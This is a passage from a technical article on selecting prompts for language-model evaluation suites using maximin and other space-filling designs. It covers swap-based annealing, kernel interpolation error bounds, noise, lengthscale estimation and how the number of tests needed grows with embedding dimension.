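Perrin and Cannamela treat the tests as particles that repel one another. Their program moves each test according to the force from the others, then adjusts the design so that the values of each single variable are also well spread. This makes the method a good choice if only a few variables matter and the engineer doesn't know which. An evaluator has less reason to want this spread, because a single coordinate of a text embedding usually has no clear meaning. The method applies to bounded convex domains and avoids piling up tests at the boundary. In the paper's experiments on cubes, clustering produced the designs that covered the whole space best.

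Another approach is to generate a large pool of candidates inside the domain and select the design from it. Huang, Joseph and Ray recommend this because it works with any selection criterion. They improve on plain rejection sampling by replacing each hard constraint with a soft one and tightening it in stages. With an existing method of this kind, 1,205 of 2,385 points fell inside the domain, compared with 14 in the earlier example. But softening a constraint requires a numerical measure of how badly a point violates it, so a yes-or-no check is not enough.

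### Swapping prompts in a finite pool

When an evaluator chooses from an existing collection of prompts, selecting the N prompts with the largest separation is still NP-hard, as Resende, Martí and colleagues note in *GRASP and Path Relinking for the Max-Min Diversity Problem*, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Annealing can still be used if each iteration swaps a selected prompt for an unselected one instead of taking a Gaussian step. The temperature rule stays the same.

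Rex Kincaid published a version of this method in 1992. According to Resende and colleagues, it started at a temperature equal to the largest distance in the pool and multiplied the temperature by 0.89 after each round of 10n proposed swaps, where n is the size of the pool. It stopped after 80 rounds. For a pool of 10,000 prompts, that would be 8 million proposed swaps, none of which requires running the model under test.

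A finite pool of prompts removes the difficulty that led to Algorithms 2 and 3. If the program draws the replacement uniformly from the unselected prompts, the density ratio depends only on distances between prompts, so the program can apply the full correction of Algorithm 1.

Auffray and colleagues shrink the Gaussian steps as the search proceeds, so late moves adjust test positions only slightly. An evaluator choosing from a fixed pool of prompts can't make such fine adjustments, because each swap moves a test at least as far as the nearest unselected prompt. If that prompt is 0.3 away in the embedding space, no sequence of swaps can shift the test by 0.01. The evaluator can imitate shrinking steps by drawing replacements from a prompt's 1,000 nearest neighbours at first and its 10 nearest later. In a pool of tight clusters, however, the 10 nearest neighbours may all belong to one cluster,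 and the test can then never leave it. Occasional swaps with prompts from anywhere in the pool would prevent this.

Most swaps also leave δ unchanged, a problem that Resende and colleagues call a "flat landscape". Their search therefore starts with items that belong to a closest pair. It accepts a swap that either increases δ or keeps δ the same and leaves fewer selected items at that distance from their nearest neighbour. The second condition closely resembles the tie-break in the definition of a maximin design, and it lets the search make progress when several pairs are equally close.

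*A simple and effective algorithm for the MaxMin diversity problem* (Porumbel, Hao and Glover, 2011) describes a search that uses no temperature. It drops the item that has been in the design longest, then adds the unselected item farthest from those that remain. With 200 tests and a pool of 10,000, there are 1.96 million possible swaps, but the search examines only about 9,800 additions per iteration. To do so quickly, it stores the distance from every item in the pool to its nearest selected item. The largest of these distances among the unselected items is the covering radius h, so the evaluator can check exactly for gaps with almost no extra computation.

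Farthest-point sampling already achieves at least half the maximum separation, so these searches can at most double it. Swapping points afterward can also break its guarantee that h ≤ δ, so the evaluator has to repeat the check. A sensible procedure is to start with farthest-point sampling and keep an annealed design only if its covering radius is smaller.

The size of the gain for real prompts is uncertain. Porumbel and colleagues tested their method on 120 standard problems with 100 to 500 points each, and Kincaid used pools of 25, but neither experiment involved text embeddings. An evaluator can still measure the gain, because comparing δ and h for two candidate suites requires only the embeddings, not the model's answers.

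## The error bound for kernel interpolation

The covering guarantee concerns only distances between inputs. The second premise connects it to f by bounding the surrogate's error in terms of the largest gap. We first define the functions this bound covers, then prove it assuming that the evaluator knows the kernel K and measures f without noise.

### Kernels, native spaces and norms

A symmetric kernel K is positive definite if, for any inputs z₁, …, z_m and any weights c₁, …, c_m,

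Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j K(z_i, z_j) ≥ 0.

In a Gaussian process, this double sum is the variance of c₁f(z₁) + … + c_m f(z_m), and a variance can't be negative. We also assume that, for distinct inputs, the sum is zero only when all the weights are zero.

Fixing one input of the kernel at z gives a function of the other input, K_z. For the usual kernels, K_z is a bump centred on z. The native space of K consists of all weighted sums of these functions and the limits of such sums. For a sum g with weights c_i, the double sum above is the squared norm ‖g‖².

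The norm measures roughness. Suppose K equals 1 at distance zero and 0.98 between two neighbouring inputs, z₁ and z₂. The function 50K_{z₁} − 50K_{z₂} equals 1 at z₁ and −1 at z₂, and its norm is 10. The weighted sum of K_{z₁} and K_{z₂} that equals 1 at both inputs has a norm of about 1. A function that changes a lot over a short distance needs large weights of opposite sign, which give it a large norm.

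The native space has an inner product, written ⟨g, g′⟩, for which ⟨f, K_x⟩ = f(x) for every f in the space. This reproducing property lets us write the value of f at a point as an inner product.

The kernel interpolant s is a weighted sum of N bumps, one centred on each test. It has the smallest norm of all functions that agree with f at every test, so ‖s‖ ≤ ‖f‖. An evaluator can compute ‖s‖ from the results, which gives a lower limit on how rough f is. No number of results gives an upper limit on ‖f‖, because f could have a tall spike between two tests.

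### Deriving the bound

The derivation has four steps.

1. The interpolant's prediction at x is a weighted sum of the measured values, s(x) = Σ u_i(x)f(x_i). The weights u_i(x) depend on the kernel and the design, but not on f.
2. By the reproducing property, the error is an inner product: f(x) − s(x) = ⟨f, K_x − Σ u_i(x)K_{x_i}⟩.
3. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that an inner product is never larger in size than the product of the two norms. Hence |f(x) − s(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · P_X(x), where P_X(x) = ‖K_x − Σ u_i(x)K_{x_i}‖ is the power function.
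4. For many kernels, P_X(x) ≤ G(h), where G is an increasing function that tends to zero with h. A maximin design has h ≤ δ, so its error is at most ‖f‖ · G(δ) everywhere in the domain.

Auffray and colleagues use the last inequality as the theoretical justification for maximin designs. It bounds the error by the product of two factors, one that depends on the function and one that depends on the design, and the evaluator controls only the design.

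The power function has an explicit formula,

P_X(x)² = K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K_X⁻¹ k(x),

where K_X is the N-by-N matrix of kernel values between tests and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each test. No measured value of f appears in it, so an evaluator can compute it for a proposed suite before running a single prompt.

The formula also gives the variance of a noise-free Gaussian process at x. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) proves that P_X(x) is exactly the largest error at x over all functions of norm 1. The usual 95% interval of a Gaussian process, 1.96 standard deviations either side of the prediction, therefore has the same width as the guarantee for functions of norm 1.96. The result also means that improving the bound in the third step requires knowing more about f than its norm.

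The simplest choice of G in the fourth step uses only the nearest test. Adding tests never increases the power function, because it provides more bumps for approximating K_x. If K equals 1 at distance zero and φ(r) at distance r, with φ positive and decreasing, the nearest test alone gives P_X(x) ≤ √(1 − φ(h)²). For example, if every prompt in a pool has a correlation of at least 0.8 with some test, the power function is at most 0.6 throughout the pool. This bound holds for a domain of any shape and for any h, but it is weak because it ignores the information about x from the other tests.

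### How fast the limit falls

Better choices of G combine many tests, and the rate at which they fall depends on the smoothness of the kernel. The Matérn kernels are a family indexed by an order α > 0, and a higher order means smoother functions. For these kernels,

P_X(x) ≤ C · h^α once h ≤ h₀,

where C and h₀ don't depend on the design. Halving the covering radius halves this limit when α = 1 and divides it by eight when α = 3.

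*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* proves a local version, in which h is the largest gap within a fixed distance of x. When x is near the edge of the domain, part of that neighbourhood lies outside the domain, where there are no tests. A guarantee for the whole domain therefore needs a condition on the domain's shape. The usual one is the interior cone condition, described in *Random points are optimal for the approximation of Sobolev functions* (Krieg and Sonnleitner, 2020). It requires every point of the domain to be the tip of a cone, of fixed size and angle, that lies entirely inside the domain. Bounded convex regions and many regions with notches satisfy this condition, but a region that tapers to an infinitely sharp spike does not.

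A finite pool of prompts contains no cones, so only the nearest-test version of the bound applies to it directly. To get the faster rates, an evaluator has to treat the pool as part of a continuous region and use that region's covering radius, which may be much larger than the pool's.

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−θr²), is smoother than any Matérn kernel, and its limit falls faster than any power of h. Auffray and colleagues give G in the form C · exp(−c/h²). Karvonen, Särkkä and Tanaka (2019), in *Kernel-based interpolation at approximate Fekete points*, quote a slower standard bound for an interval,

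|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ 2‖f‖ · exp(C · log(h)/h),

which holds once h is small enough. On [0, 1], the constant C is at most 1/48. At h = 0.1, the right-hand side is then at least 1.24‖f‖, which is useless because the error can never exceed ‖f‖ for this kernel even without any tests. At h = 0.01, it could be as low as 0.00014‖f‖. The fast rate begins to help only after the tests are already close together. With more input variables, the constants in the usual Gaussian bound get worse rapidly, as Luh (2007) notes in *An Improved Error Bound for Gaussian Interpolation*.

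The bound also applies to fewer functions with the Gaussian kernel. The series that Karvonen and colleagues give for its native space on an interval implies that the space contains no constant function except zero. If a model answered 80% of prompts correctly everywhere in the domain, its accuracy function would have an infinite norm, and the bound would give no guarantee. Practitioners avoid this by first fitting a constant or a simple trend and then interpolating what remains. Matérn spaces do contain constants on a bounded domain. *Introduction To Gaussian Process Regression In Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2023) identifies these spaces with Sobolev spaces, which consist of functions with a given number of square-integrable derivatives.

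### An exact example on an interval

We can calculate the power function exactly in one simple case. The domain is [0, 1] and the kernel is K(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|/0.5), the Matérn kernel of order 1/2 with a lengthscale of 0.5. The tests are evenly spaced and include both ends, which is the maximin design, so neighbouring tests are 2h apart.

With this kernel, a prediction between two neighbouring tests depends only on those two. The power function is largest halfway between them. If ρ = exp(−h/0.5) is the correlation between the midpoint and each neighbour, the correlation between the neighbours is ρ². Putting these into the formula gives

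P² = 1 − 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²) = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) = tanh(h/0.5).

The largest value of the power function is therefore √tanh(h/0.5). Multiplying it by the norm gives the guarantee.

| Tests | h | Largest power function | Error limit, norm 1 | Error limit, norm 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 4.9 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 101 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 10,001 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

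If f is a success rate, an error limit of 1.0 is uninformative, because success rates always lie between 0 and 1. If f has norm 1, 101 tests guarantee every prediction to within 10 percentage points, but the same guarantee takes 10,001 tests if f has norm 10. Halving the limit takes about four times as many tests, so the limit shrinks no faster than the standard error of an average from random sampling.

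An evaluator who knew only δ would get an even weaker guarantee. With 101 tests, δ = 0.01 and the nearest-test version of G(δ) is 0.20, twice the true maximum. Computing the power function itself is better whenever the kernel is known.

To see what these norms mean, we can write the norm for this kernel as

‖f‖² = ½f(0)² + ½f(1)² + ¼∫f′(x)² dx + ∫f(x)² dx,

where f′ is the slope of f. A constant success rate of 0.71 has a norm of about 1. A success rate that follows a sine wave between 0 and 1 and completes nine cycles across the interval has a norm of about 10.

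For that sine wave, the actual error with 101 tests is only about 0.02, but the guarantee is 1.0 because it covers every function of the same norm. One such function is zero at all 101 tests and rises to 1 halfway between two neighboring tests. A model's success rate also has a norm of about 10 if it is 1 everywhere except in one such narrow gap, where it falls to zero. An evaluator with these 101 tests would see a perfect score. To rule out such a failure, the evaluator would need more tests or a reason to believe that the norm is smaller.

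### Separation and numerical stability

Besides limiting h, a large separation distance helps keep the predictions stable. A computer finds the weights of the bumps in the interpolant by solving a system of linear equations with the kernel matrix K_X. If two tests are nearly identical, so are two rows of the matrix, and a tiny change in the data can then produce a large change in the predictions.

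Suppose f has the same true value at two tests 0.01 apart, but small measurement errors make the results differ by 0.02. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(r/0.5)²), the interpolant fits this difference with a steep slope that continues beyond the two tests, and the prediction about 0.35 away is off by 0.43. If the tests are 0.1 apart, the same measurement errors shift the prediction at that distance by about 0.04.

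The condition number of the matrix, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, measures this sensitivity. For two tests with correlation ρ, it is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). At a distance of 0.01, this is about 5,000 for the Gaussian kernel above and 100 for the exponential kernel of the previous example, although the Gaussian kernel is smoother and has the better error rate.

In larger designs, the kernel matrix can become ill-conditioned because its smallest eigenvalue gets close to zero. *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression* (Climaco and Garcke, 2023) collects the relevant results. The largest eigenvalue is at most N times the largest entry of the matrix, wherever the tests are. For a Gaussian kernel, the known lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue falls exponentially as 1/δ² grows, where δ is the separation distance between tests. Farthest-point sampling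 keeps δ above half its maximum, so it also protects against near-singular matrices. On two of three collections of molecules, it reduced the condition number of the kernel matrix nearly tenfold compared with other selection methods.

Good spacing can't completely remove the conflict between accuracy and stability. Suppose the power function at some untested x is 0.001, so the prediction there is very accurate. If the evaluator adds x to the design, the smallest eigenvalue of the new matrix is at most P_X(x)², or one in a million. To prove this, take the vector with entry 1 for x and −u_i(x) for each old test. Its length is at least 1, and multiplying the matrix by it on both sides gives exactly P_X(x)². Adding a test whose result the surrogate could already predict almost perfectly therefore makes the matrix nearly singular. The common remedy is to add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal,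 but the surrogate then no longer passes exactly through the measured values.

Separation also matters when f is rougher than the native space allows. *Stability of convergence rates* (2022) distinguishes proofs that use the power function, as above, from proofs that use sampling inequalities, which can cover functions outside the native space. In *On the optimal shape parameter for kernel methods*, Wenzel and Santin (2026) summarize the resulting rates for root-mean-square error with Matérn-type kernels. The error converges more slowly for rougher functions and faster for functions with enough extra smoothness, with an exponent up to twice as large. These results require quasi-uniform tests, so a small covering radius is not enough.

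An evaluator who trusts a particular kernel can choose tests without using distances, either by adding each new test where the power function is largest or by choosing all N tests together to maximize the determinant of K_X. Tests chosen the second way are called Fekete points, and they avoid near-duplicates because two identical tests make the determinant zero. For a Gaussian kernel on an interval, Karvonen and colleagues proved that the error bound for an approximate version of these points shrinks roughly like exp(−½N log N). The standard bound for evenly spaced tests on [0, 1] has 1/48 or less in place of the ½. Even spacing is therefore a sensible default for an evaluator who is unsure of the kernel, but the theory doesn't show that it is the best design for every kernel.

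### The aircraft-engine test

Because the limit ‖f‖ · G(h) concerns the largest error, a design that lowers it may do little for predictions at most other inputs.

Auffray and colleagues found this pattern in their aircraft-engine code. They predicted the engine's flow rate from eight inputs describing the flight conditions. They built four designs of about 1,300 runs each, fitted a kernel surrogate to each design, and checked each surrogate's predictions at 1,300 new points drawn uniformly from the domain.

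| Design | Usable runs | δ | Largest relative error | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, by annealing | 1,249 | 0.33 | 3.5% | 0.47% |
| Uniform random | 1,284 | 0.15 | 5.2% | 0.49% |
| Truncated Latin hypercube | 1,275 | 0.14 | 6.9% | 0.48% |
| Sobol' points | 1,277 | 0.15 | 7.7% | 0.46% |

The maximin design had the smallest maximum error, even though it had the fewest usable runs. It also had the lowest mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors. The mean relative errors were almost identical across designs. The Sobol' design had the lowest mean but also the highest maximum.

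The evidence is limited because the comparison includes only one design of each kind. The largest error for each design also comes from a single test point out of 1,300, so luck may explain part of the difference.

The theorem also doesn't cover this experiment. The kernel had a separate lengthscale for each input and an adjustable exponent, all estimated from the data, but Auffray and colleagues point out that their theory covers only a Gaussian kernel with one common lengthscale. If the flow rate changes ten times faster with altitude than with humidity, the kernel's distance measure stretches the altitude axis, and a design that is maximin in the original coordinates is no longer maximin in the stretched ones. The result shows that spreading the tests can still help in practice, but it doesn't confirm the bound.

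### A bound without a kernel

Climaco and Garcke proved a similar limit with weaker assumptions. It covers any surrogate whose predictions change at a limited rate, including neural networks, and it applies to a finite pool and to noisy measurements. For absolute error, it is

largest expected error ≤ h · (L_f + L_s) + ε + ε_X.

Here L_f is the fastest rate at which the expected measurement changes with distance, and L_s is the same rate for the surrogate's prediction. The noise term ε is the average distance between a single measurement and its expected value, and ε_X is the surrogate's largest expected error on the tests. In the proof, each untried input is at most h from its nearest test. Over that distance, the expected measurement changes by at most hL_f and the prediction by at most hL_s.

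This limit falls only in proportion to h, and the evaluator can't calculate it in advance because L_s depends on the fitted surrogate. The noise term ε can also dominate. For a single pass-or-fail answer with success probability p, ε is 2p(1 − p), which reaches 0.5 when p = 0.5. The limit for predicting a single answer then can't fall below 0.5, however close together the tests are. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the noise term.

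Climaco and Garcke tested the idea on three collections of between 7,165 and 130,202 molecules, predicting a chemical property using between several hundred and 1,307 features. They chose between 1% and 10% of each collection as training data, using farthest-point sampling, random selection and two methods that pick representative points. They then trained two surrogates, a Gaussian-kernel model and a neural network, and repeated each selection five times.

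Farthest-point sampling gave the lowest maximum error on all three collections with both surrogates. It didn't substantially reduce the average error, and for the neural network it sometimes gave a higher average error than another method did. In another experiment, on the forces within moving molecules, it again reduced the largest errors, but for one of the three molecules its average error was consistently worse than that of random selection.

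Most of the benefit came from a few isolated molecules in each collection, which were more than twice as far from their nearest neighbour as the average molecule. Farthest-point sampling picked these early, and the other methods mostly missed them. When Climaco and Garcke chose the first 2% of a collection by farthest-point sampling and the rest at random, the largest error was about the same as when they used farthest-point sampling throughout. For an evaluator, this suggests filling a small part of the suite with outlying prompts and choosing the rest in some other way.

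The benefit disappeared when distance was barely correlated with differences in the property being predicted. In the three main experiments, the correlation between the distance between two molecules and the difference in their property was 0.15 to 0.27. For two other properties of the same molecules, it was 0.07 and −0.03, and farthest-point sampling no longer reduced the largest error significantly. The correlations in the successful cases were also weak, so distance can be useful without being a good predictor of behaviour. An evaluator can calculate the same correlation for any prompts that already have results.

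### When random tests are as good as the best ones

One theoretical reason that spreading the tests does so little for average error is that random tests leave only a few large gaps, which make up a small part of the domain. Consider 100 tests on [0, 1]. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring tests are about 0.01 apart. If they are random, the largest gap is about 0.05 on average, five times as wide. But the average distance from an input to its nearest test only doubles, from about 0.0025 to 0.005. As the number of tests N grows, the ratio between the largest gaps grows in proportion to log N, while the ratio between the average distances stays at 2.

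Krieg and Sonnleitner turned this observation into a theorem for bounded convex domains. They studied the smallest worst-case error that any prediction method can achieve from the given points, over all functions of Sobolev norm 1. For the Sobolev spaces that correspond to Matérn kernels, their result depends on how the error is measured.

For mean absolute error, uniformly random points are as good as the best possible design, up to a constant factor. The relevant quantity is the average, over the whole domain, of a power of the distance to the nearest test. For root-mean-square error or the largest error, the relevant quantity is the covering radius, and random points do slightly worse. N random points are then as good as N/log N well-placed ones, again up to a constant factor. For 1,000 random tests, N/log N is about 145, but because the constants are unknown, we can use this result only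 to describe the rate of improvement as tests are added, not to count how many tests are wasted.

The theorem allows evenly spread designs to have smaller constants than random ones. For example, a maximin suite could have half the mean error of a random one at every N. Krieg and Sonnleitner leave open how the constants depend on the number of dimensions, which matters a great deal for text embeddings.

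The same theorem covers estimating the average score over the domain. Random points are again as good as the best ones, up to a constant factor, provided the evaluator combines the results using weights that exploit the smoothness of f. A plain average doesn't exploit the smoothness, and its standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

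## When the kernel is unknown and the answers are noisy

The error bound holds for a known kernel and exact measurements. But evaluators of language models have to estimate the kernel from the same test results they use for prediction, and each result is partly random.

### Estimating the lengthscale

After choosing a type of kernel, an evaluator must still estimate its lengthscale, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the lengthscale that makes the observed results most probable. If the estimate is too long, the surrogate looks more accurate than it is. With 11 evenly spaced tests on [0, 1] and the exponential kernel from the earlier example, an estimated lengthscale of 0.5 gives a largest predictive standard deviation of 0.32. If the true lengthscale is 0.05, the correct value is 0.87.

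Evenly spaced tests provide little evidence about short lengthscales. The 11 tests are at least 0.1 apart, and at that distance the correlation is 0.007 for a lengthscale of 0.02 and 0.00005 for a lengthscale of 0.01, so the results look unrelated in both cases. Two tests 0.01 apart would have a correlation of 0.61 for the longer lengthscale and 0.37 for the shorter one, and an evaluator with enough such pairs could tell the two lengthscales apart.

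Zhang, Cole and Gramacy (2018), in *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates*, measured the effect on simulated data, where they knew the true lengthscale. They used 2^(d+1) tests in d dimensions, from 8 tests in two dimensions to 128 in six. For each of 30 lengthscales, they generated 1,000 designs of each type, simulated the results from a Gaussian process, and compared the maximum-likelihood estimate with the true value.

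Maximin designs gave worse estimates than Latin hypercubes or uniformly random tests in up to five dimensions, but better ones in six. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the lack of short distances between tests, which biases the estimate toward long lengthscales. They attribute the reversal to the corners of the cube, where maximin designs put many of their tests. The distances between corners vary more in higher dimensions, which happens to improve the estimates.

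Their remedy is to choose a design by the distribution of its pairwise distances. They first tried to make all distances equally common. These designs beat maximin designs in low dimensions but did not beat random designs. The random designs that had given the best estimates turned out to have many short to medium distances and few very long ones. Designs built to match this pattern with a beta distribution gave better estimates than all the standard designs. A hybrid that is also a Latin hypercube did about as well.

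A poor choice of initial tests can also harm later predictions. In a two-dimensional example, Zhang and colleagues began with 8 tests and added 56 more, each where the surrogate was most uncertain, re-estimating the lengthscale after every test. Over 1,000 repetitions, random and distance-based starts led to much smaller errors than maximin or Latin hypercube starts, even after all 64 tests. When the estimated lengthscale is too long, new tests go to the edges of the domain, where they do little to correct the estimate. Maximin starts also did worse than random ones when the aim was to find the lowest point of a function, a task similar to searching for failures.

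These experiments used small designs and a Gaussian kernel with a single lengthscale. Zhang and colleagues write that "maximin designs can be awful", but that they work very well when the lengthscale is known. This suggests that an evaluator could spread out most of the prompts in a suite and use a few for close pairs, such as a question and its paraphrase, which a maximin design would exclude.

No finite set of results can identify the best lengthscale with certainty. Wenzel and Santin show this for its inverse, the shape parameter. For any shape parameter, f could be exactly the interpolant it produces from the existing results, in which case that parameter would predict f perfectly and other values usually would not. They also show that the best value can change as tests accumulate. In one experiment, they added a slight crease to a smooth function on the unit square. One shape parameter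 was clearly best with 10 tests, but its advantage had disappeared with 600, because most of the error then came from the crease.

### When f is rougher than the kernel allows

A kernel also fixes how smooth f must be, and f may be rougher. Its norm is then infinite and the original bound is useless. Narcowich, Ward and Wendland (2006), in *Sobolev Error Estimates and a Bernstein Inequality for Scattered Data Interpolation*, proved error estimates that cover such functions. Wynne, Briol and Girolami (2020), in *Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness*, extended this work and made the role of the design explicit. Suppose f has t square-integrable derivatives, but functions in the native space have T, which is more. Once h is small enough,

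largest error ≤ C · ‖f‖_t · h^(t − d/2) · M^(T − t),

where M is the mesh ratio and ‖f‖_t is a norm that requires only t derivatives. The smoothness of f sets the rate, and M raises the limit when tests are unevenly spaced.

This is a reason to prefer maximin designs. In two dimensions with t = 2 and T = 4, the error bound is proportional to h · M². A maximin design on a connected domain has a mesh ratio M of at most 2, so M² is at most 4. For Sobol' points in the plane, M grows at least in proportion to N^(1/4), while h shrinks like N^(−1/2). h · M² therefore doesn't tend to zero, and the bound doesn't guarantee convergence, although the actual error may still fall.

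*Scattered Data Interpolation on Embedded Submanifolds with Restricted Positive Definite Kernels* (2010) reports the same kind of penalty for functions on smooth surfaces. This is relevant to text embeddings scaled to length 1, which lie on a sphere.

An evaluator can also avoid the penalty without a maximin design by choosing a kernel that is no smoother than f. This removes M from the bound, but the rate is slower if f is much smoother than the kernel. Wenzel and Santin note that regularization, which lets the surrogate miss the measured values slightly, can also provide the necessary stability.

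For the finitely smooth kernels that Wenzel and Santin study, tuning the lengthscale doesn't restore the lost rate when f is rougher than the native space. Every lengthscale then gives the same rate of convergence in root-mean-square error, though the choice can still change the size of the error at a given N. When f is smoother than the native space requires, a good lengthscale can improve the rate.

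All these rates require t > d/2. For functions that are merely continuous, Ehring, Vogel and Haasdonk (2025) proved in *Escaping the native space of Sobolev kernels by interpolation* that the root-mean-square error still tends to zero if the tests are quasi-uniform and each design contains the previous one, but they give no rate.

Ehring and colleagues also describe a way to check whether f is too rough for the native space. As tests fill the domain, the interpolant's norm stays bounded if f belongs to the space and grows without limit if it does not. A jump in f shows how this growth affects the guarantee. Suppose a model's success rate jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere in [0, 1], and the evaluator uses the exponential kernel with lengthscale 0.5. Going from 101 evenly spaced tests to 10,001 raises the interpolant's norm from about 5 to about 50 and lowers the largest value of the power function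 from 0.10 to 0.01. Their product stays at 0.5, which is the error halfway between the tests on either side of the jump. Adding tests narrows the region where the surrogate is wrong but does not reduce the largest error.

### Inputs that do not matter

Distance can also be misleading when some inputs have no effect on f. The eight corners of a unit cube are a maximin design for eight tests. If only one of the three inputs matters, the tests include just two values of it, four times each. Other values of that input can be as far as 0.5 from the nearest tested value, whereas eight evenly spaced values would reduce that distance to at most 0.07. Engineers expect this because usually only a few of a simulator's inputs have much effect.

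A Latin hypercube guarantees an even spread of tests over each input separately, but not over pairs or larger groups of inputs. Joseph, Gul and Ba (2015), in *Maximum projection designs for computer experiments*, proposed a criterion for spreading tests over every group of inputs. For each pair of tests, they multiply the squared differences in all the coordinates and take the reciprocal. A maximum projection design minimizes the average of this reciprocal over all pairs. For example, the points (0, 0) and (1, 0.1) are about as far apart as (0, 0) and (0.7, 0.7), but the reciprocal is 100 for the first pair and about 4 for the second. If two tests share a value of any input, the reciprocal is infinite.

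Joseph and colleagues compared these designs with maximin Latin hypercubes for 100 tests and ten inputs. The maximin Latin hypercubes had better separation when all ten inputs counted, but the order reversed when just one input was dropped. Neither design was clearly better on a measure of coverage, which matters more for the error bound. *Lattice-based designs possessing quasi-optimal separation distance on all projections* (He, 2017) pursues the same aim by rotating regular lattices.

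Maximum projection designs systematically neglect the corners of the domain, which biases a plain average of the results. Vořechovský and Mašek (2026) found this in *Uniform maximum projection designs for computer experiments* by generating 10,000 designs for each of several settings. They correct the bias by measuring distance as if opposite sides of the cube were joined, so that no region counts as an edge.

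Another approach is to find out which input variables matter before placing most of the tests. Ba, Myers and Wang (2018), in *A Sequential Maximum Projection Design Framework for Computer Experiments with Inert Factors*, add tests in stages and screen out variables that have no effect, so the final design fills the space of the remaining ones.

These methods are harder to apply to text embeddings. They spread tests out within groups of coordinates, but the property that affects a model's success, such as the number of reasoning steps, may correspond to a direction that combines hundreds of coordinates. A maximum projection design isn't designed to spread tests along such a direction. Uniformly random tests almost always take N different values along any given direction, but those values are unevenly spaced. An evaluator who can label prompts by difficulty, length or language could apply a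 projection design to those labels instead, or use other models' scores to learn which directions matter.

### From interpolation to regression

To avoid reproducing the noise in the results, a regression surrogate adds the noise variance σ² to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix. If f has mean zero before any measurement, the prediction becomes

s(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K_X + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

where y lists the results and I is the identity matrix.

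Suppose an evaluator expects a success rate of 0.5 on a prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single pass-or-fail answer has a noise variance of 0.25 when the success probability is 0.5. After one pass, the prediction rises only to 0.57, because the noise is much larger than the expected variation in f, whereas an interpolant would rise to 1. After eight passes in ten runs, the noise variance of the average is 0.025 and the prediction rises to 0.68.

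The added term also weakens one argument for maximin designs. The smallest eigenvalue of the new matrix is at least σ², no matter how close two tests are, so near-duplicate prompts no longer make the predictions numerically unstable when the noise is substantial.

### Repeating a prompt or adding a new one

For a prompt with a success probability of 0.5, the average of 10 runs has a standard error of √(0.25/10) = 0.16, so an observed rate of 0.3 or 0.7 would not be unusual. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 runs, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,500. Each of those runs could have tested a new prompt instead.

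Suppose an evaluator can make at most 1,000 runs on prompts along the interval [0, 1]. The success rate is near 0.5 and changes by at most 0.01 over a distance of 0.01. The surrogate copies the result of the nearest test.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error | Largest change in f from the nearest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
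| 1 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.5 |

Ten prompts with 100 runs each give the best balance in this table. With 1,000 prompts, the evaluator has almost perfect coverage but learns very little about each prompt.

A regression surrogate can get similar precision from 1,000 different prompts by averaging over neighbours. Away from the ends of the interval, the 100 prompts nearest to any input all lie within about 0.05 of it, and their average also has a standard error of about 0.05. If f rises steadily, the differences on either side cancel, so the new prompts do slightly better than the repeats. But the evaluator has to know how wide a range is safe to average over, which depends on the lengthscale. Repeating a prompt measures its success rate without assumptions about its neighbours.

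Repeats also help estimate the kernel. If two similar prompts get different results, the cause may be a real difference in f or noise, whereas differences between runs of the same prompt can only be noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeats for this purpose when the data are noisy. In their terms, a repeat is a pair of tests at distance zero, which a maximin design never contains.

The best number of repeats varies between prompts. Estimating a success probability of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 19 runs, while estimating one of 0.5 with the same standard error takes 100. An evaluator could run every prompt a few times and then repeat the ones with mixed results. The surrogate should still allow for noise in a perfect record, because a prompt with a success probability of 0.75 will pass ten runs out of ten about 6% of the time.

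Noise also makes the error shrink more slowly as tests are added. Wynne and colleagues proved that the expected root-mean-square error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−t/(2t + d)) when the tests are quasi-uniform, the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, and the kernel has suitable smoothness. Without noise, the rate is N^(−t/d). For a function with two derivatives in two dimensions, these rates imply that cutting the error to a tenth takes 10 times as many tests without noise and 1,000 times as many with it.

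## How the number of tests grows with dimension

The dimension d appears in the exponents of all these rates. It also limits how small the covering radius h can be for a given number of tests, and this limit determines whether the fourth premise (N is large enough) can hold.

### The volume argument

Suppose the domain is a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If every input lies within h of a test, then N balls of radius h centred on the tests cover the domain, so their total volume is at least the domain's. A ball's volume is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. Hence N · h^d ≥ 1, or

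N ≥ h^(−d).

For h = 0.5, this means at least 4 tests in two dimensions, 256 in eight, 65,536 in sixteen, and about 10^154 in 512 dimensions, an ordinary size for a text embedding.

The same inequality gives h ≥ N^(−1/d). With 1,000 tests, h cannot fall below 0.03 in two dimensions, 0.42 in eight, 0.65 in sixteen or 0.987 in 512. A single test at the centre gives h = 1, so in 512 dimensions the other 999 tests reduce the covering radius by at most 1.3%. Changing the shape of the domain doesn't help much, because Pronzato and Zhigljavsky prove the inequality for any closed and bounded region, with a constant that depends on its volume.

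Nogales Gómez, Pronzato and Rendas (2021), in *Incremental space-filling design based on coverings and spacings*, give the best designs for one and two tests on a cube with sides of length 1. The best single test is at the centre. The best two tests lie on opposite sides of the centre along one axis, each a quarter of a side length from it. Adding the second test reduces h from 0.71 to 0.56 in two dimensions, but only from 11.314 to 11.305 in 512 dimensions.

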